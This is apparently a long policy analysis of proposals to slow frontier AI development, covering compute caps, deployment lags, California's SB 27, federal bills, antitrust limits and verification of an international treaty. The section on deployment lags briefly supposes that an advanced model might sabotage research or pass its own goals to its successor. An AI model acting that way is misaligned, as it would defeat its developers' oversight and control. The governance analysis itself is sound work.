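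How quickly safety research lowers the risk matters even more to the case for delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured this in units of risk, and asks what a regulator could promise without knowing it. In the paper's scenario, the regulator wants to cap the danger at roughly 1 per cent a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without new safety work, the final model's danger would be 57 times the cap, so researchers must halve it almost six times. The scenario assumes that each halving takes about three months with all of a company's computing power, or about 17 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay the company has 30. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed.

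Gan also finds that customers would lose less if a company put all its chips into safety first and then followed its original development schedule. If its computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for work that would have taken half of them, and can keep many of the others on safety. In a version that just meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the such plan with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose about 4 per cent. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements and on the assumption that knowledge gained from weak models is useful for strong ones.

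Economists have measured the value of a life, but only for small risks that individuals face separately. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider the risk of everyone dying much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild. If they are right, all of Jones's estimates of acceptable risk are too high.

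## Would a slowdown concentrate power?

A slowdown could let the leading AI companies shut out smaller rivals, and it could give governments dangerous control over computing, research and speech. Both risks depend heavily on which rules governments choose. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power in whichever company or state first automates AI research.

### The charge against the leading companies

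In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of this. In September 2026 he wrote that they wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). At the end of November he called the requirements Amodei had proposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes his view that such rules cannot work for the many small custom models businesses use.

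Jensen Huang said in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it", which Amodei angrily denied. That November, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". These critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Huang sells chips to companies across the industry, and Meta had built its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

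EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, suggests that a pause could also help the leading companies by heading off stricter laws, giving them time to recover what they have spent, and hiding a stall in progress. The last suggestion fits badly with how fast models improved in 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked for everyone to slow down.

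### Who would pay for each rule

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose tests, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on AI, but half the budget of a start-up spending $40 million.

Whether the start-up has to pay depends on how much training compute triggers the rules. A bill Anthropic drafted sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Sacks objected in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second needs about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2.50 an hour,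 that costs about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $1.7 billion.

His point about small custom models is weaker. Businesses usually make these by adjusting an existing model with little extra compute, and a law can exempt them by counting only the added compute.

A threshold based on money protects start-ups better. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensing every developer would put start-ups at a disadvantage, since a start-up waiting for its first licence has no older product to bring in revenue.

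Narrow rules leave gaps, however. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and alter. Rules meant to slow the frontier can still use a high threshold, because only the companies at the frontier advance it. But rules to stop models from helping people make bioweapons may have to cover much smaller developers.

Limits on speed also delay companies, which cannot easily make up the lost time by spending more money. The table shows who would bear the main burden of each rule.

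| Rule | Who bears most of the cost | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits above 10²⁵ FLOP | Start-ups just over the line | Helps the leaders |
| The same duties above $500 million in revenue | Large companies | Small |
| A licence for every developer | Start-ups and universities | Helps the leaders a lot |
| Deployment lag for frontier models only | Companies whose AI does much of their research | Helps followers |
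| R&D compute cap, the same share for all | Everyone, in proportion | Keeps the company with most chips ahead |
| Safeguards required above a capability threshold | The first to reach it, and open-weight developers | Depends on the safeguards |

Amodei suggested the last two in September. According to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

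Sacks's cartel charge applies even if start-ups pay nothing. Companies that agree to slow down together save money on training while their customers wait longer for better products. In 1969 the American government brought an antitrust case against the big carmakers for agreeing to hold back anti-pollution equipment. An antitrust waiver for pacing would therefore need to be narrow, require officials to attend the companies' discussions, and bar any talk of prices or customers.

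### Protecting the leaders or letting followers catch up

Suppose the leading company is six months ahead. If a law halves its speed but doesn't slow its followers, they catch up within a year. If the law halves everyone's speed, a follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead doubles. A complete halt at the current frontier would let followers catch up in six months, after which companies would compete on price and service.

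The leading companies would still have more customers and chips, and perhaps stronger unreleased models. VandeHei and Allen cite reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If a pause banned training but not release, those companies could add safeguards and release the models one by one, while rivals could not train anything to match them.

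A limit set well below the frontier would protect the leaders most. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using current AI that is safe. OpenAI might keep selling a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, while no newcomer could train with more than a thousandth of that. The treaty would also ban research into better algorithms, which is the other way newcomers could catch up. This would be very bad for competition, but the treaty is meant to prevent extinction, and someone who thinks that risk is high may accept the harm.

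### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone can run or change it. This lets start-ups, universities and smaller countries use AI without depending on a few companies. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. A law that requires lasting safeguards above some level of capability may therefore in effect ban open release above that level, even if the tests are cheap.

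Such a ban could be justified for a model that helps people make a pathogen. It would look much more like protection for the leading developers if it covered abilities that anyone can already buy access to through closed models. A fair test would be how much danger open release adds.

This conflict would grow during a long slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. A government that still wanted to hold back today's frontier capabilities would then have to regulate many of the companies Sacks is worried about.

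### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published details of a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

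Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now:

- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer.
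- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.
- The bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar (2026). This draft does not seem rigorous, though Hashim praises its provisions on company security and automated AI research. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also weighed federal rules and pre-emption together. He called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far but judged it net-negative because it overrode so much state law.

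*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the reaction put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's framework in bill form and that some pacing ideas were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was a very bad sign even as an opening offer. Cimino promised to revise the pre-emption language. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). His November essay had said that federal law should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further.

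Sacks thought the draft would burden too many companies, while safety advocates thought it would hardly restrain Anthropic. The advocates were describing a less obvious kind of regulatory capture, in which the leading companies get a weak regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern in the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that passed mostly reflected what companies already did.

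### The powers a slowdown gives governments

The court hearing in Anthropic's draft would make it weak against a dangerous model, but would also protect a company from a vindictive government. Anthropic has reason to want this protection after its dispute with the Pentagon. One compromise would let an agency halt a model immediately for two weeks, but require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

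A pacing law would need only fairly limited powers, such as the power to put evaluators in a few companies and to stop a training run. Even so, Parekh says Amodei's proposals come close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

A global halt would require much more. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need official approval. At the prices used above, a run of that size costs about $17,000, so the rule would affect many university laboratories. Governments would also interview researchers and gather intelligence on them, and thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

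The treaty restricts research because better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues consider it wrong to monitor home computers, so they would limit what specialists may study instead. In the United States this could violate the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code. The treaty also restricts research that endangers verification, and officials could use that clause to silence someone who had found a flaw in the inspections.

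Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They propose multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency, and note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. These safeguards are thin. The governing council would start with only the United States and China, and neither has much reason to object when the other uses the treaty against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues also expect that the treaty may have to restrict more research if other approaches to AI look promising. Independent courts and an expiry date would help in a democracy but do little for Chinese researchers.

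### The power a race gives the winner

Scher and colleagues reply that racing carries a greater risk of concentrating power than a slowdown does. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, control may rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". Those people could gain economic and military power that no election or court could check.

Automated research makes this more plausible because it increases the value of a short lead. The best models' research taste now doubles every three months, so even a six-month lead is large, and the leader could use its models to pull further ahead.

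But a lead in research does not automatically bring political power. Rivals a few months behind would soon have similar systems unless the winner acted quickly to stop them, and bottlenecks in factories and laboratories would give those rivals time to catch up. Still, the free market Sacks defends is not very open at the frontier, where a single training run can cost over a billion dollars. A well-designed pacing law could leave power more widely spread than a race would. The comparison is much less clear for a decades-long global halt, because its enforcement powers would last just as long.

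### Telling sincere support from self-interest

The best evidence of a company's sincerity is that it makes sacrifices its rivals do not. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. These sacrifices are real but small. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) points out that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI has disclosed that it paused training its most capable models in September, but its November proposal for shared limits includes no government enforcement.

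Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, on the day of Amodei's November essay, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company. The rise is little evidence of his motives. It may also have been ordinary volatility, since the price had already recovered by more than 10 per cent from its low the week before.

Companies' private requests are more informative, and the leaked bill counts against Anthropic. But Amodei has since asked for government power to stop internal training runs, and he says that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting the reverse. A revised bill with both provisions would be good evidence that Amodei means it. So would Anthropic's support for exempting smaller rivals, or for keeping the limits after a competitor had overtaken it.

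Even proof of selfish motives would not settle whether pacing is a good idea. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. Lifland, who has no frontier model to sell, wants a stricter slowdown than Amodei does.

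## How could one country slow its own developers?

A government can slow AI companies by limiting how much of their compute they use for research, how new the models that assist with that research can be, or how much risk a company may take. No American law sets any of these limits yet. SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would set the first two.

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published four options in *How to pace the US frontier* a week after the employees' letter, having spent about a week working them out. They would start with a pause, replace it with either limits on research compute or a deployment lag, and move to a ceiling on risk once outside assessors were ready.

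### Reserving every chip for customers

The simplest rule would require a company to use all its compute to run finished models for customers, leaving none for training new ones. An auditor would count the chip-hours used for anything else, and because the limit would be zero, there would be little room for dispute.

Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could require pacing today with essentially no preparation. They may be right about the engineering, but no federal law lets officials tell a company how to divide its chips.

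A company could cheat by renting chips through another firm, or by selling access to an affiliate that used it for research. Its staff could also keep thinking up better methods to use after the pause, which would add to the overhang. A rule that covered every chip would also stop the company's safety experiments. Lifland and colleagues treat this option as a stopgap.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

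A looser rule would let some research continue. In the group's example, at least 70 per cent of compute goes to customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else. The company would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions, so its rivals would get any advance in capabilities that came from it. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research. The government would also track how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast.

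*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its use of compute. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it and which model and data it used. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into categories. Work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, and an independent auditor checks them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for customers.

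The obvious ways to cheat are to mislabel capabilities research and to use chips that are missing from the log. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method would not withstand a determined company. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a 15 per cent limit might be using 21 per cent.

Reserving so much for customers may also be a mistake. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) modelled where extra chips for safety research should come from if a regulator limits both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Taking the chips from customers, with most of the safety work done early, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also took chips from capabilities research lowered it by less than one further percentage point.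 But 51 per cent is still a terrible risk, and a regulator who accepted a longer delay could reach a different answer.

### A worked example of a compute cap

An R&D compute cap limits the share of compute that may go to frontier research. How much it slows progress depends on how far researchers can manage without chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

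speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If Dean and Larsen's example company had to cut the share of its compute used for research from 64 per cent to 15, its research compute would fall to 15/64, or 23 per cent, of its old level. If its researchers were all human and it kept them, progress would fall to 0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52 of its old speed, and a year's progress would take about 23 months. But AI agents run on the same chips, so if agents did all the research and their number fell in proportion, progress would fall to 23 per cent of its old speed, and a year's progress would take more than four years.

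| Research share allowed | Speed if labour is unchanged | Speed if labour shrinks with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (no cap) | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 59% | 31% |
| 15% | 52% | 23% |
| 5% | 32% | 8% |

These speeds assume that the company's total compute stays the same. If the total triples every year, roughly as American AI computing capacity did in 2024 and 2025, 15 per cent of it will equal the original research compute after about 16 months. The cap therefore delays the growth of research compute by about 16 months but does not stop it. For a longer delay, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage.

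In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very fast recursive self-improvement) by a year. They doubt a year is enough and would use it to set up something more durable.

Tadepalli offers some evidence that chips matter this much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50 per cent, but this estimate assumes that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive, which would have made commercial sense.

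### Making researchers use older models

Under a deployment lag, a company can train a new model but must wait before using it to build the next one. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a model should not help with AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training.

The faster AI improves, the more this lag slows a company's research. Research taste now doubles every three months by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, so a nine-month-old model would be about an eighth as efficient at choosing experiments as the newest one. At the rate before December 2025, it would have been nearly two-thirds as efficient. The lag also gives people time to study a model before it is in a position to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

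In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both, because a cap slows a company immediately, while a lag has more effect once AI does most of the research.

An auditor would need to know which model helped with which job. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could ignore the lag on any unmonitored chips, so a lag needs nearly the same chip records as a cap. Companies also keep adjusting their models after the main training run, so the law has to define when training ends. Otherwise a company could present a much stronger model as an update to an old one.

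### A ceiling on risk

Caps and lags slow both safe and dangerous research. Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep its existential risk below 1 per cent a month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from the company's evidence. A company could then develop AI faster if it made its work safer. For instance, it might choose an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but easier to control. It would have no reason to do this under a compute cap.

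Even a limit of 1 per cent a month allows a risk of more than 11 per cent over a year. The bigger problem is that nobody can measure the risk. Serious people's estimates of the danger from advanced AI range from 5 to 75 per cent, so a company could look for an optimistic assessor, and a government that disliked a company could rely on a pessimistic one. Lifland and colleagues admit that this option is the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. By December the group was arguing against pacing on this basis for now.

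IFP, a think tank, suggests a compromise. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous. A company that crossed this threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that work to safety research or to products for customers. This would avoid slowing anyone too early, but it would work only if tests detected the crossing in time.

### California's SB 27

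SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, contains a cap and a lag. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of its sponsors. The best analysis so far is *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They advised another sponsor, the Secure AI Project, so they are not neutral, but they list many faults in the bill.

The cap applies to any "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a company may use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

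The lag starts from the company's last change to a frontier model's weights (its parameters). During the lag, the company may train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve frontier training.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank, so nobody can yet say how much it would slow anyone. It does set dates:

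- On 1 April 2027 the cap and the lag take effect.
- In July 2027 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services gains the power to limit the rate of progress in other ways and to set a minimum share of compute for safety.
- On 1 October 2028 independent checks begin on the companies' reports of how they use their compute.

The April date is ambitious. An ordinary California statute takes effect the following January, so this one would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to take effect sooner.

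The 18 months without independent checks are a serious weakness. Companies would have to publish monthly reports, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, but the regulator could not audit them during that time. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, and would presumably pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Start-ups could use a large company's newest model for AI research without any lag, and the results might then reach the large company.

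The attorney general could ask a court to order a stop to a violation and to impose a fine. The maximum fine is the higher of $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, but that percentage is blank too. At $1 million a day, a single violation would cost $365 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion on AI might pay that to stay ahead, but it could not simply pay to ignore a court order.

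In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a similar bill a year ago, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but now thinks fully automated AI research may be less than a year away and considers the risk worth taking. Some OpenAI employees also support the bill, though one of them worries about caps set as a percentage of compute.

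Becker's colleagues introduced other AI bills on the same day. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53, the state's existing frontier law, which mostly lets companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence. The Assembly's speaker supports AB 1, and Mowshowitz expects it to pass in similar form.

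### Why exempting smaller models may defeat the bill

Neither the cap nor the lag covers models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues consider this the bill's worst fault. They think methods are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold could beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A company would then do its research with small new models and lose very little.

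That seems too pessimistic if companies train both kinds of model in the usual way. Leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match a nine-month-old model trained with about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A nine-month-old model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would still be far ahead. To close the gap, training would have to become 100 times more efficient in nine months.

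However, companies can train a small model to imitate a large one, a method known as distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for far less compute. Whether a distilled model falls under the exemption may depend on whether the law counts the compute that went into the large model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warned that such ambiguities could let companies get round legal thresholds.

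The exemption could weaken the cap even without distillation. Researchers usually test new methods on small models before they risk an expensive training run. If those experiments do not count as frontier research, a company could run as many as it liked and save its permitted share for the final run.

Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the exemption. This need not burden start-ups, because the $1 billion test already excludes them. The test also needs fixing. It counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company might avoid the cap altogether by moving its research budget to smaller models.

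### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published a week before SB 27, also includes a deployment lag, which he calls a waiting period. Amodei wants a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
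3. Every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and the successor builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

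The waiting period and the capability thresholds would limit speed directly. The thresholds are similar to the AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk, and both would require officials to make the difficult judgment of whether safety improvements were good enough. Amodei prefers the thresholds to compute caps. Lifland thinks compute caps are the better option, but he supports the waiting period.

Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. Its six-week postponement of a training run causes a delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures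 are medians from a very uncertain model.

Lifland's figures are for a wait that applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might escape it by releasing a series of modest upgrades. SB 27 avoids this problem because its lag restarts whenever the company changes the weights.

Embedded evaluators would make any of these rules easier to enforce. They could check which model a company's researchers were using, compare the chip logs with what staff were working on, and notice if a "safety" project was improving capabilities. Anthropic has started working with evaluators of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

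A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and it is most likely to do so when they are about to report something that would cost it money. AB 1 would legally require companies to give evaluators access. That access would still not slow a company down unless the evaluators had a limit on the speed of AI development to enforce.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

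| Proposal | Who tests the models | How it controls them | Can it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Officials can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards before release or internal use | Yes |

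The MONITOR Act might delay a product by months, but requiring a licence to release a model does not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Compute is one such input, so CAISI could presumably impose a cap like SB 27's. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

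Most of these powers would begin 18 months after the bill became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, CAISI could set its first speed limit around the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters mostly expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027. Even if this happens a year later than they expect, the speed limit would come too late to slow it.

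The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, has not formally joined the revised version. All three proposals will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, so it could conflict with California's bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

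### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The leading companies could agree on a cap or a lag among themselves without legislation, but that might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges usually condemn agreements between rivals to limit output, even if the rivals meant well. A joint promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to wait 90 days before using new models in research could count as such an agreement.

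The companies would reply that they were protecting the public. An American engineers' society tried a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The case for pacing rests on almost exactly that claim. A shared testing standard would be easier to defend because it needn't restrict how fast anyone works.

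The penalties can include a $100 million fine for a company and up to ten years in prison for its executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Companies may ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to an agreement, but a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing.

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone and allows rivals to lobby together for regulation. It also allows them to obey a law that slows each of them separately, so SB 27 would need no antitrust waiver, but a voluntary agreement between rivals to slow down probably would.

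### Asking a court to stop development

The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying to slow developers through a lawsuit, which requires neither a new law nor an agreement. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

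An order against all five companies would remove each one's fear of falling behind the other four, but the nonprofits will probably struggle to get one. Under the state's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, and they have lost neither to a catastrophe that has not happened. They may be able to count what they have spent responding to the companies' conduct as a loss, since the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time in a 2023 case about a health insurer. The judge would then have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what research the companies may still do, without an agency to measure either.

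## What would an international agreement contain, and could it be verified?

An international agreement would probably limit training compute, require monitoring of most AI chips and restrict research into better methods. Governments could probably detect secret training on the scale of today's leading models. They could not yet reliably enforce the much lower limit in the most detailed draft treaty, and secret research would be even harder to detect.

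National rules apply only to developers in one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The draft treaty they published at MIRI in November 2025 therefore aims to cover every country, starting with those two.

### What MIRI's draft would ban

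The rules depend on how much compute a training run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The upper limit is a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Developers could retrain older models with up to 10²³ FLOP. A technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

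Under the draft, each country would punish violators on its own territory. If a government broke the rules or never joined, members would start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

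### The arithmetic behind the 16-chip limit

The draft's limit of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites follows from how long a small cluster would need for a forbidden run:

time = training compute ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)

An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in FP16, a 16-bit number format. Sixteen of them running at half capacity perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years.

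Scher and colleagues give half those times, one week and two years, because they assume training in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number. An H100 performs about twice as many FP8 operations a second as 16-bit ones. The draft counts both equally, so a developer who trained in FP8 would reach the limits twice as fast. In either format, someone with a legal cluster could pass the approval threshold within weeks without an inspector noticing, but would need years for a banned run.

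### Finding the chips that already exist

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: finding hidden chips, tracking new ones, and controlling what monitored chips do. It argues that as the limits get lower, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

Governments would start by requiring owners to declare their chips and checking the declarations against sales records. They would then look for large undeclared sites using satellite images and electricity data. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Governments would have to find smaller sites mostly through sales records, interviews with technicians, and informants.

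The table combines MIRI's timetable for finding clusters with the time each would need for a banned run in FP16 at half capacity.

| Cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding it | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, sales records |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
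| 100 | 8 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 4 years | Year 2 | Declarations, sales records, black-market monitoring |

The deadlines look safe only because each row shows the smallest cluster in its group. A hidden site with 5,000 chips could finish a banned run in under five days, half the time the schedule allows for finding it. The treaty text is stricter than the timetable, since it gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit.

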